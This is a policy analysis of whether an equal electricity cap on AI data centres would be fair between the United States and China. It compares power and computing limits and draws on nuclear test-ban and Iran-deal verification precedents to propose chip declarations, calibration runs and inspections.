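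Three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Servers for those H200s would need about 3.8 GW, while Huawei's 2026 mix of Ascend chips would need about 7.8 GW to provide the same computing. Under a 4 GW cap, China could therefore power all of the H200s, but only enough Ascends to provide about half as much computing.

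Bessent has described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. Without a cap, Beijing's preference for domestic chips mainly makes China use more electricity and spend more money. Under a binding power cap, the same preference would leave China with about half the computing it could have had with H200s.

Smuggled chips would be particularly hard to detect. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that they may escape inspectors' financial and supply-chain checks because they lack formal records. A power meter wouldn't reveal them either, because operators could replace weaker chips with them without increasing the load.

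Barnett also expects that states may stockpile chips if they anticipate restrictions. A power cap would give states a reason to stockpile the most efficient chips available. China, for example, would benefit from buying H200s before a cap took effect, even if it couldn't yet use them all.

### A second effect of export controls

Without a power cap, a country with inefficient chips can make up for them by using more electricity. China has done this with subsidised power and large systems such as the CloudMatrix. Without a cap, export controls raise the cost of computing and limit how many good chips China can get. A binding cap removes the option of using more electricity, so any difference in efficiency becomes a difference in computing. The controls would then reduce China's computing even if it could make as many Ascends as it wanted.

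The country that controls the best chips would therefore gain bargaining power. If the United States let China replace its Ascends with Blackwell chips under an unchanged 1 GW cap, China's computing would rise from 0.38 million to about 1.3 million H100e. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to advanced chips as the main reward for accepting regulation and inspections. Under its proposal, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the chips. With a power cap, that reward would be worth most to countries whose own chips are inefficient.

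A power cap could also make an agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. A power cap combined with the present export controls would make it harder for China to catch up, so it is unclear whether an equal cap would be fair.

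The Sanders bill combines a data-centre rule with an export ban. The United States would stop exporting chips, networking equipment and storage for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The ban would apply to allies as well as to China. Countries under the ban could keep building data centres but would have to fill them with hardware from elsewhere.

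But a cap on American data centres could also create pressure to export more chips. In the 5 GW example, about 5.2 million H100e of American chips would have no power, about six times Huawei's 2026 output. American companies would want to buy fewer chips, so Nvidia would have a stronger commercial reason to sell abroad and ask for export licences. If other countries had no cap, American companies could also run their surplus chips there.

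Chinese companies could try to do the same by renting chips in countries with spare power. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 makes this harder, at least for American chips in data centres outside China. Chinese companies could still build data centres abroad with Ascend chips, if Huawei made enough of them.

### Replacing chips without changing the load

Under a fixed power cap, any party that can buy better chips can get more computing over time. A site that replaced its CloudMatrix systems with GB200 racks would get about 2.3 times as much computing from the same power. A site that replaced H20 servers would get about six times as much, because those servers provide only about 205 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,250 for GB200 racks. Someone monitoring only the site's power use might notice a dip during the replacement, but nothing afterwards.

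The leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a party that always had the newest chips would get about 5.4 times as much computing from the same cap after five years. A party that depends on Huawei would probably gain less, because most of the extra speed in Huawei's next chips will come from extra silicon. The gap in computing between the parties could therefore start at 3.3 times and grow much wider without either party breaking the agreement.

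Replacing chips costs money, and companies often keep them for several years. A power cap would make early replacement more attractive, because a company that can't get more power can only increase its computing by changing its chips. The companies with the most money and the best access to Nvidia's chips would benefit most.

The Sanders bill might prevent this, because it covers "upgrading" as well as construction. The bill doesn't define the term, but its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so a court could decide that replacing the racks is an upgrade. The press release for the House version, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), refers to the "expansion" of existing data centres. If the law covered only expansion, operators could replace chips as long as they didn't make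 the site larger.

Each 100 MW of CloudMatrix systems contains about 69,000 Ascend 910Cs. A party that replaced these chips could sell them, store them or install them in a hidden site. Satellites may miss sites smaller than about 10 MW, and a site of about that size could hold about 6,900 of the old chips. A large stock of idle chips would also let a party expand quickly if it left the agreement and had spare power. The MIRI draft deals with these risks by requiring parties to bring their chips into monitored facilities. A cap on power alone would not count idle chips, because they draw no power.

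## Would an equal power cap be fair?

An equal power cap would treat the United States and China equally in megawatts but not in computing. With the chips that Nvidia and Huawei are making in 2026, a cap of 2 gigawatts (GW) on each country would cut US AI computing by about 78% and China's by about 13%. The United States would still have 3.3 times as much AI computing as China. An American negotiator could object to the larger cut, and a Chinese negotiator could object to the remaining gap.

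### Four standards of equality

A treaty could aim for equal megawatts, equal computing, equal reductions from present levels or equally capable AI systems. The table applies each standard to the earlier cap example, in which the United States has half of Nvidia's 2026 output and China has only Huawei's. The levels are illustrative. Under equal computing, each country is limited to 0.77 million H100e, the amount China could run on 2 GW.

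Capability is hard to quantify, so the last row uses training output as a rough substitute. Cunningham's training estimates imply that one H100e of Nvidia hardware is worth 1.6 to 2 H100e of Huawei hardware.

| Rule | United States | China | US computing as a multiple of China's | Computing given up (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 11.5 million H100e on 9.2 GW | 0.88 million H100e on 2.3 GW | 13 | – |
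| 2 GW each | 2.5 million on 2 GW | 0.77 million on 2 GW | 3.3 | 78%, 13% |
| 0.77 million H100e each | 0.77 million on 0.6 GW | 0.77 million on 2 GW | 1 | 93%, 13% |
| Each halves its computing | 5.8 million on 4.6 GW | 0.44 million on 1.1 GW | 13 | 50%, 50% |
| Equal training output | 0.4–0.5 million on 0.3–0.4 GW | 0.77 million on 2 GW | 0.5–0.6 | 96–97%, 13% |

If each country cares mainly about its position relative to the other, they would rank the four rules in opposite orders. The United States would rank halving first, equal megawatts second and equal training output last. China's ranking would be the reverse, with equal megawatts third.

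The level of the cap also matters. At 5 GW each, the United States would give up about 45% of its computing and China none. At 1 GW each, the United States would give up 89% and China 56%.

An equal percentage cut would preserve the thirteenfold gap and reward whoever built the most before the starting date. If the cut applied to power instead of computing, a country could switch off its least efficient chips first. China's H20 servers need about 1.1 GW to provide only 224,000 H100e, so if they are counted too, halving China's power would reduce its computing by about 41%.

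The history of arms control suggests that a state given a lower quota than others may resent it and leave. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below present levels. That treaty also limited Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of what the United States and Britain were each allowed. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

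Equal capability would be the hardest standard to administer, because capability depends on staff and software as well as chips. Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can narrow the gap by letting a laboratory with little computing copy some of the stronger model's results.

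A treaty could instead set one capability ceiling for everybody. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on devices built into AI chips to check or enforce rules, lists limits on capability test results among its options. But a shared ceiling would stop the United States first, because its models are ahead.

### Who would gain from equal megawatts?

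Nobody seems to have published a comparison of equal megawatts with equal computing as treaty limits. Except for views attributed to named people and organisations, the arguments below are inferences from the hardware figures.

One objection to an equal power cap is that it would write the effect of American export controls into a treaty. The United States stops China from buying Blackwell and Rubin chips, and would then propose a limit under which each side's total computing depends on how much its chips can do per megawatt. If China could buy the same chips, both countries would get the same computing from 2 GW.

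Whether the United States gains from an equal power cap depends on the alternative. Its computing lead over China would fall from 13 times with no agreement to 3.3 times under the cap, but it would still do better than under equal computing or an equal power cap without export controls. The fairness objection is therefore strong against limiting megawatts instead of operations, but weaker against having a cap at all. It would become stronger if, after signing, American companies filled their allowance with Rubin chips and widened the gap again.

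The United States is also only partly responsible for the 3.3-fold gap. A megawatt of H200 servers supports about twice as many H100e as a megawatt of Huawei's 2026 chips, and a megawatt of Blackwell racks supports about 1.6 times as many as a megawatt of H200 servers. Multiplied together, these two differences produce the 3.3-fold gap. American rules alone account for the difference between Blackwell and the H200. The two governments share responsibility for the difference between the H200 and Huawei's chips, because Washington licensed H200s and Beijing held back most of the imports.

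Beijing could reply that it avoids American chips because Washington can cut off the supply, and recent events support that reply. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, the latest American restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. Alibaba and Tencent have told investors that Chinese laboratories will increasingly need domestic chips. The United States had also cut Huawei off from TSMC before the controls on AI chips began, so it is partly responsible for the weakness of Huawei's chips.

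### Simplicity and choice

An equal power cap has practical advantages. The parties would not have to agree on how to score a chip that lacks an 8-bit mode, or on how much memory bandwidth should count. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer terms. A megawatt is also easier to define than an H100e. Negotiators would still have to settle whether the cap covers cooling, and whether it limits a site's capacity or its consumption.

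Outsiders can also check power better than they can check computing, which matters because the two sides trust each other so little. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao names verification and a lack of strategic trust as obstacles to arms control talks between the two countries. A limit on computing that nobody could check would favour whichever side was more willing to cheat.

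An equal cap would be easier to check in the United States than in China, because American companies file permits and tell investors about their sites, while Chinese operators disclose much less. Outside monitoring alone would probably expose American violations sooner.

Export controls weaken another argument for equal megawatts, which is that states choose their own hardware and should accept the consequences of picking inefficient chips. China can choose only between domestic chips and, at most, licensed H200s, and Russia and Iran can't count on even those. The argument does apply to the part of China's gap that comes from refusing H200s, although Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

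### Equal computing and the larger power allowance

A limit on computing is more closely tied to the dangers of AI than a limit on power. Scher and colleagues note that, as of mid-2025, more capable and therefore more hazardous models took larger training runs. Computing used to run finished models also matters, because AI systems can help researchers find better algorithms, which then produce better AI research assistants. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests capping the total computing in data centres to weaken this feedback loop. A cap in megawatts would let the party with better chips do more computing and so advance the loop further.

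The number of operations is still only an approximate measure of risk. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, which is one reason Scher and colleagues set their proposed limit below what some existing models used. A country with better software would also get more out of an equal allowance of operations. By Cunningham's training estimates, that software advantage is less than twofold, smaller than the 3.3-fold difference in computing per megawatt.

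An agreement to limit risk need not treat both countries equally. Scher and Thiergart imagine a crisis in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and an American company has built a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments agree on inspections, mostly in the United States because China has little computing to inspect. China might also receive the previous generation of AI models or a share of the economic benefits. The United States bears nearly all of the burden in this arrangement because it is the source of most of the danger.

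The main objection to equal computing is that the country with less efficient chips would need more electricity. In the table, China would use 2 GW to run 0.77 million H100e, while the United States would use 0.6 GW for the same amount. If China later replaced its Ascends with Blackwell chips, the same 2 GW would support 2.5 million H100e, more than three times its allowance, and a power meter would show no increase.

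To do this, China would need about a million Blackwell chips, which together have roughly a ninth of the computing that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Smuggling that many would be difficult, though replacing only some of its chips would be easier. If the United States relaxed its controls, full replacement would be possible at once. The danger also depends on how the treaty uses power. The objection is serious if inspectors rely on electricity readings, because they would have to accept 2 GW as normal in China. If the treaty limits computing and inspectors identify the chips, nobody has to grant China a power allowance.

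Refusing the extra 1.4 GW would not remove the risk either. China plans to add about 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, so it could supply another 1.4 GW with less than 0.1% of the new capacity. It would still have to build and cool the data centres, which takes time and is visible from above. Denying China buildings that already have power would delay a breach by the time it takes to build new ones.

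A treaty could also give the parties equal authority instead of equal power caps. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a mutual veto, under which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding an operating licence. According to the paper, states probably wouldn't use the veto regularly, and its purpose would be to give lagging states a way to press the leaders to slow down or share technology. The veto might no longer be a sufficient guarantee, however, if the states' technology and economies drifted far enough apart. A veto would suit China better than equal megawatts, since its value to China doesn't depend on how efficient Chinese chips are.

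### Does abundant electricity make up for weaker chips?

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*). American data centres often wait years for grid connections, and the International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Li (2026, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*) cites a Wood Mackenzie analysis that American grid operators will be able to serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 GW that data centres have requested. Li calls electricity the shortest stave in the American barrel, meaning the factor that limits the United States most.

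The two countries' data centres nevertheless use similar amounts of power. Li gives about 170 billion kilowatt-hours for Chinese computing centres in 2025 and about 192 billion for American data centres in 2024, or average loads of about 19 and 22 GW. These figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. Even 28% of the American requests would be about 280 GW, far more than the caps under discussion, though companies often file requests for more than they intend to build.

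Patel and colleagues argued in April 2025 that China has no power constraint, only a shortage of silicon. They point out that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as there is in the whole American grid. The 2026 figures support their argument. To match the 11.5 million H100e of the American party in the table, China would need about 30 GW of Huawei's current chips. Running them all year would take about 2.5% of China's 2025 generation, before cooling. But Huawei would need 13 years to make the chips at its 2026 rate.

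Others agree. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that China invests heavily in energy, talent and computing, and meaningfully lags only in computing. Qian thinks cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't make up for its lack of advanced ones. She adds that China's total electricity is a poor guide to how much is available for AI, because industry uses almost two-thirds of it. That is a fair correction to the popular comparison, but 30 GW is still a small load for a system of China's size.

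OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its lead in AI while an "electron gap" with China persists. Elon Musk predicted that China would eventually have far more computing than the rest of the world, partly because of its electricity. OpenAI and Musk's companies want more power quickly, and his prediction will hold only if China gets enough chips to use its electricity.

Abundant power therefore makes up for inefficient chips only when there is no binding cap, and only to the extent that China has chips to use it. China has few chips in 2026, so a 2 GW cap would barely constrain it. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China would have far more chips and could probably power them if there were no cap. A 10 GW cap would stop China from using its spare electricity just when that electricity had become valuable, while the United States would keep its more efficient chips.

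The United States would also lose less under the cap than the table suggests if grid delays would have left some of its chips idle anyway. In effect, the cap would limit power, which China has in plenty, but not chip quality, where the United States is ahead. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably see this as a second handicap.

### What officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials have attacked the export controls, but none seems to have said publicly what unit a fair limit on AI should use. In November 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington restricted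 the renting of chips abroad.

Chinese officials speak about AI governance in general terms. Guo has called for a "fair and equitable" global system under the United Nations and for talks with Washington based on fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Top diplomat Wang Yi wants the two countries to discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from Chinese leaders and scientists on keeping AI under control. None of the statements it quotes proposes a limit on computing or electricity, although MIRI favours such limits and would have had good reason to include one.

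China Central Television came closer to stating conditions. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the broadcaster called in a post for a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition, and for proof from the United States that any rules would bind its own companies equally. An equal power cap would easily meet the second demand, since a cap of 5 GW would bind only American companies. It would do badly on the first, because the gap it left between the parties would come from trade restrictions, not from any difference in danger.

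Chinese suspicion extends to the American debate about slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He also wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" and urged policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to lock in the American advantage, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα* (in Greek). In the same report, Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

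Scholars in China describe the controls in similar terms. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, argues that slowing competitors has become as important to Washington as staying ahead. A centre at Fudan University sees the licensing of some chips as a compromise that still aims to deny China a stable supply of advanced computing. Neither discusses power caps, but an equal cap that left the controls in place would fit their description of US policy.

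American officials have mostly rejected limits rather than debate which would be fair. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress reports. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at China's top laboratories are similarly reluctant to slow down, because they think they are months or more behind and want to catch up first.

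Some American analysts who take the risks seriously also want a bigger lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that extending it would allow more time to manage risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. That aim fits equal percentage cuts, which preserve the gap, and conflicts with equal computing, which removes it. Equal megawatts would cut the 2026 lead to about a quarter of its size. It is unknown whether that would be enough for Washington. When Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody gave her a clear answer.

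## How could an agreement correct for unequal chips?

An agreement could limit computing instead of power, score each chip by its type, and use electricity readings to check what the parties declare. Verifying that the racks hold the chips the operator declared is harder than scoring the chips. A party that declared Huawei Ascends but ran Nvidia Blackwells would get about 2.6 times its allowed computing from the same electricity. Negotiators met similar problems with nuclear tests and uranium enrichment.

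### Soviet tests that looked too big

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

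Magnitude measures the size of the waves on a logarithmic scale. The constants A and B came from explosions of known yield, most of them American tests in Nevada. The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock beneath test sites.

The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is cooler, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal there. Without a correction, the Nevada formula overstated Soviet yields. It gave 300 kilotons for a 1965 American test of 80 kilotons in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well.

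Estimates of the correction varied. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988), a study for the US Congress, gives 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives 0.4 to 0.5 in practice, because most American tests took place in softer rock. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives about 0.45 for the Kazakh site. By its formula for large Nevada tests, ignoring a bias of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by 2.7, and ignoring a bias of 0.45 multiplies it by 3.7.

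In 1976 the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests far above the 150-kiloton limit. A year later its scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2. If the true bias was 0.45, a legal 150-kiloton test would still have looked like about 310 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Sykes later recalculated the yields of tests at the Kazakh site from 1976 to mid-1988. The five highest estimates were between 157 and 170 kilotons, close enough to 150 to be consistent with compliance.

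In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from both countries measured one nuclear test in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. They put a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. For the Soviet test, Sykes cites press reports of 115 kilotons from the American instruments and 122 from the Soviet ones. Seismologists could then compare a known yield with the signal it produced. The governments also exchanged yields for five earlier tests at each site. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibration to reduce the uncertainty in Soviet yields from a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 to about 1.3.

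The on-site method also had errors. It put the yield of the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The State Department said the test had complied.

The United States ratified the treaty in December 1990. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says the experiment built the confidence that made ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical that the technical dispute mattered much. They argue that several US administrations did not want further limits on testing and used the uncertainty to delay them.

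Outside estimates of Chinese computing can also be too high. Applying Blackwell's efficiency to Huawei's Horinger campus overstates its computing by a factor of about 2.6, almost the same error as the uncorrected Nevada formula. Under the 1974 protocol, the two sides would exchange yield data only after ratification, so they argued for twelve years without it. Parties to an AI agreement could calibrate before any limit took effect.

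Export controls could also obstruct a laboratory in China that had Blackwell chips for comparison, as earlier controls obstructed a seismic station in the Soviet Union. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for the station, in the Russian city of Obninsk. The United States then withdrew the offer because the equipment fell under technology controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

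The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspectors could stop using intrusive on-site methods once they had calibrated a test site, because the rock would stay the same. But an operator can change the chips in a data centre within weeks, so inspectors there would have to keep coming back.

### Counting centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with centrifuges of unequal output. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and newer types do several times as much work as older ones. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), which mean the same thing for every type of machine. An IR-1, Iran's oldest type, produces roughly one SWU a year.

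For the deal's first ten years, the negotiators mostly avoided having to convert between centrifuge types. According to the Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, Iran's main plant, at Natanz, was limited to 5,060 IR-1s. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives a total of 6,104 centrifuges, including those at a second site, Fordow, where Iran had to stop enriching. Iran could replace an IR-1 only with another IR-1, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Because only one type was permitted, limiting the number of machines also limited output.

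Iran was to bring in better centrifuges later, so the output of different types had to be converted to a common unit, the separative work unit (SWU). *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes how to measure the output of each type. Installed capacity in years 11 to 13 was to be based on the SWU per centrifuge in a working cascade, a group of connected machines, rather than on a designer's specification. Iran was also to test a small cascade of IR-4s shortly before year ten without reporting the results.

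Nobody tested this conversion in practice. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran later exceeded its limits, and the deal collapsed before year 11.

A weak point of the Iran nuclear deal was that, from year eight, Iran could build IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges and store them for later, which the Bipartisan Policy Center called a "surge capacity". Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* reports that Iran's supreme leader wanted an enrichment capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years, nearly 40 times that of the IR-1s permitted at Natanz. A limit that counted only running AI chips would also allow stockpiling.

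### A cap on computing, with power as a check

An agreement could measure unequal chips in a common unit, as separative work units (SWU) did for centrifuges. That unit could be H100-equivalents (H100e) or total processing performance (TPP), which is 12,480 for a 910C and 40,000 for a Blackwell chip.

Each party would declare how many chips of each type it has at each site, and the total score would have to stay below the cap. Inspectors would then work out how much electricity the declared chips should need:

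expected load = (number of chip A × power per chip A) + (number of chip B × power per chip B) + …

A load above this figure would suggest undeclared chips. This test works well when an operator has added chips but poorly when it has exchanged them, because the load can stay the same after an exchange.

The check could also miss some undeclared chips. Data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average, so a site could hold between a quarter and two-thirds more chips than it declared before its average consumption passed the rated load of the declared chips. Inspectors could narrow this gap by comparing the meter readings with the operator's own records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours and power draw for billing. But a company that uses its own chips has no customers to bill, so it may not keep these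 records, and a state that wanted to cheat could falsify them.

### A worked case with declared types

Suppose an agreement limits the United States and China to 300,000 H100e each and includes the table below. The power figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates for sites with these chips. They include each chip's share of the power used by servers and the network, but not cooling.

| Declared chip | Score (H100e) | IT power per chip | H100e per MW |
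|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.79 kW | 189 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 1.66 kW | 476 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.45 kW | 689 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.53 | 2.05 kW | 1,237 |

If the United States declares only Blackwells, it may run about 119,000 chips, and inspectors should expect a load of about 243 MW. If China declares only 910Cs, it may run about 380,000 chips on about 630 MW. Both would have the same peak computing, but China would use more electricity.

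Now suppose that China keeps the load at 630 MW but runs other chips.

| What China runs on 630 MW | Chips | H100e | Share of allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 910Cs, as declared | 380,000 | 300,000 | 100% |
| 910Cs, with 10% of the power going to Blackwells | 372,000 | 348,000 | 116% |
| Only H200s | 434,000 | 434,000 | 145% |
| Only Blackwells | 308,000 | 779,000 | 260% |

The United States could cheat in the same way by declaring Blackwells and running Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. If a Rubin rack draws one to two times as much power as a Blackwell rack, 243 MW would support roughly 530,000 to 1,050,000 H100e. The American gain could therefore be smaller or larger than the Chinese one. A cheating party's gain is the efficiency of the chips it runs divided by the efficiency of the chips it declares, so it does best by declaring the least efficient type it can plausibly own.

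A complete swap at the Chinese sites would be hard to hide from anyone inside the buildings. The 380,000 declared Ascends would fill about 990 CloudMatrix systems, or roughly 15,800 racks that draw about 40 kW each on average. The roughly 308,000 Blackwells needed to replace them would fill about 4,300 racks that draw about 145 kW each. China would also have to obtain those Blackwells, about 5% of the chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, and store the unused Ascends.

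Switching 10% of the power to Blackwells changes the number of chips by only about 2%, so a rough count would miss it. But about one chip in twelve would be a Blackwell, so an inspector who checked 35 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% of the power went to Blackwells, the inspector would need to check about 370 chips, but the gain would be less than 2% of the allowance.

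### Inspecting the chips

That calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any rack and open it before the operator has time to change it. It also covers only the halls the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if states granted access. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. The cameras could also show whether new ones came in.

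An H200 passed off as an H20 would be much harder to spot than a Blackwell passed off as an Ascend, because the H20 and H200 belong to the same Nvidia family. A party that declared H20s and ran H200s would get about 3.6 times its allowance. To catch this, inspectors would have to read each sampled chip's identity electronically, run a test on it, or take it apart.

A high score on a performance test proves that a chip is fast, since an operator can't speed up a slow one, but a low score proves little because the operator could have slowed the chip down. Inspectors might detect a slowed H200 because it uses less power than an H20 for the same work, but the operator could make it waste electricity on other tasks. Inspectors would need to control the software and the power supply during the test.

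Seals could reduce the number of visits. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like the equipment nuclear inspectors use, because no device can completely withstand a determined state. An inspector could check a server once, seal it, and look for a broken seal next time. Baker and colleagues still list the design of tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem. They also discuss devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Programs written for an Ascend can't run directly on an Nvidia chip, so intercepted code should help identify the hardware.

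Whistleblowers could also reveal a swap, since replacing hundreds of thousands of chips takes many technicians and drivers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and almost ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A 1% swap would involve few people, so a whistleblower would be less likely.

Meters built into the chips would count operations directly and make conversion factors unnecessary. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and operators can access them through the chip's internal software. Chipmakers might take 18 months to four years to develop reliable meters, which could take another four years to become widespread. Under a treaty, Huawei would presumably build the meters in its Ascend chips, so American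 inspectors would have to trust or test a device made by the company they were monitoring.

### Calibration runs

The Joint Verification Experiment suggests a way to fill in the table. Teams from both parties could run an agreed workload on each type of system, measure the power supply with their own meters, and divide the operations by the electricity used. Each side would see the other's hardware tested under the same conditions, and neither would need to reveal a commercial model.

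The party that owns the system has a reason to make it perform badly during the calibration. Suppose the agreement allows 30,000 PFLOP/s of sustained computing and converts this into a power limit. A CloudMatrix that reaches 30% of its peak speed delivers about 161 PFLOP/s per megawatt, so the party's limit is 186 MW. If its engineers hold the system down to 20% during the calibration, the limit rises to 280 MW. They can then return to 30% and do 50% more computing than the parties agreed to.

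This problem would be smaller if the other side's engineers could tune the software and the test counted the best result anybody achieved. But American engineers have less experience with Ascends than Huawei's engineers do, so their best result might still be too low. Software also keeps improving after the test, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's B200.

One calibration may not cover every system that uses a chip. Sykes found that even the Kazakh test site needed three slightly different corrections, one for each area, and that a single formula could not estimate yields to better than a factor of 1.4. Likewise, a small server and a 384-chip CloudMatrix that use the same chip have different network equipment and losses. The table would need an entry for each common system design, and the parties would have to recalibrate if a design changed.

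Sykes also shows how to check data that come only from the other side. Soviet scientists had published the yields of some old nuclear tests, which nobody outside the country could confirm. Sykes derived a formula without those yields, found that they fitted it, and concluded that they were close to the truth. Inspectors could likewise compare Huawei's published speeds with independent tests of chips bought on the open market before those speeds go into a treaty.

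Baker and colleagues propose repeating parts of a declared job on small clusters that both parties can physically secure. If the parties use different chips, such a cluster would need both kinds, because an Ascend job repeated on Nvidia hardware would not have the same timing and might not produce exactly the same numbers. American export rules prevent China from buying Blackwells, so the cluster would probably have to be in a third country and under American control, or operate under a special licence.

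### Separate limits on power and chips

An agreement could also limit both computing and power. The power limit would cap how much a party could gain by cheating, since even the best chips need electricity. The table uses the same 300,000 H100e limit as before, with 910Cs in China and Blackwells in the United States. The last column shows how much computing either party could reach by secretly filling its whole power limit with Blackwells.

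| Power limit for each party | United States, honest (H100e) | China, honest (H100e) | Either party, cheating (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 MW | 300,000 | 300,000 | 779,000 |
| 400 MW | 300,000 | 190,000 | 495,000 |
| 243 MW | 300,000 | 116,000 | 300,000 |

A power limit high enough to give China equal computing leaves room for a large violation, but one low enough to rule out the violation with Blackwells leaves China with about 39% of the American total. A limit in between, such as 400 MW, gives each side part of what it wants.

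Under a 630 MW limit, the United States would use only 243 MW if it complied with the agreement. If inspectors checked only that it stayed below the limit, it could add Blackwell chips until it reached 779,000 H100e. Inspectors would therefore have to compare each party's load with the chips it had declared, so the two parties would have different expected loads under a nominally equal limit.

Combined limits would also have to count stored chips, because a party could install them as soon as it left the agreement, as Iran could have done with its advanced centrifuges. Power limits slow such a breakout if the party would first have to build new substations and cooling, but not if the stored chips can replace less efficient ones.

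### Reporting ranges

Analysts could report a range for each site instead of a single number. For Horinger, the range would be 58,000 to 113,000 H100e if the chips are Ascends and the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the actual power. If the chips could be anything from H20s to Blackwells, the range would be 23,000 to 294,000.

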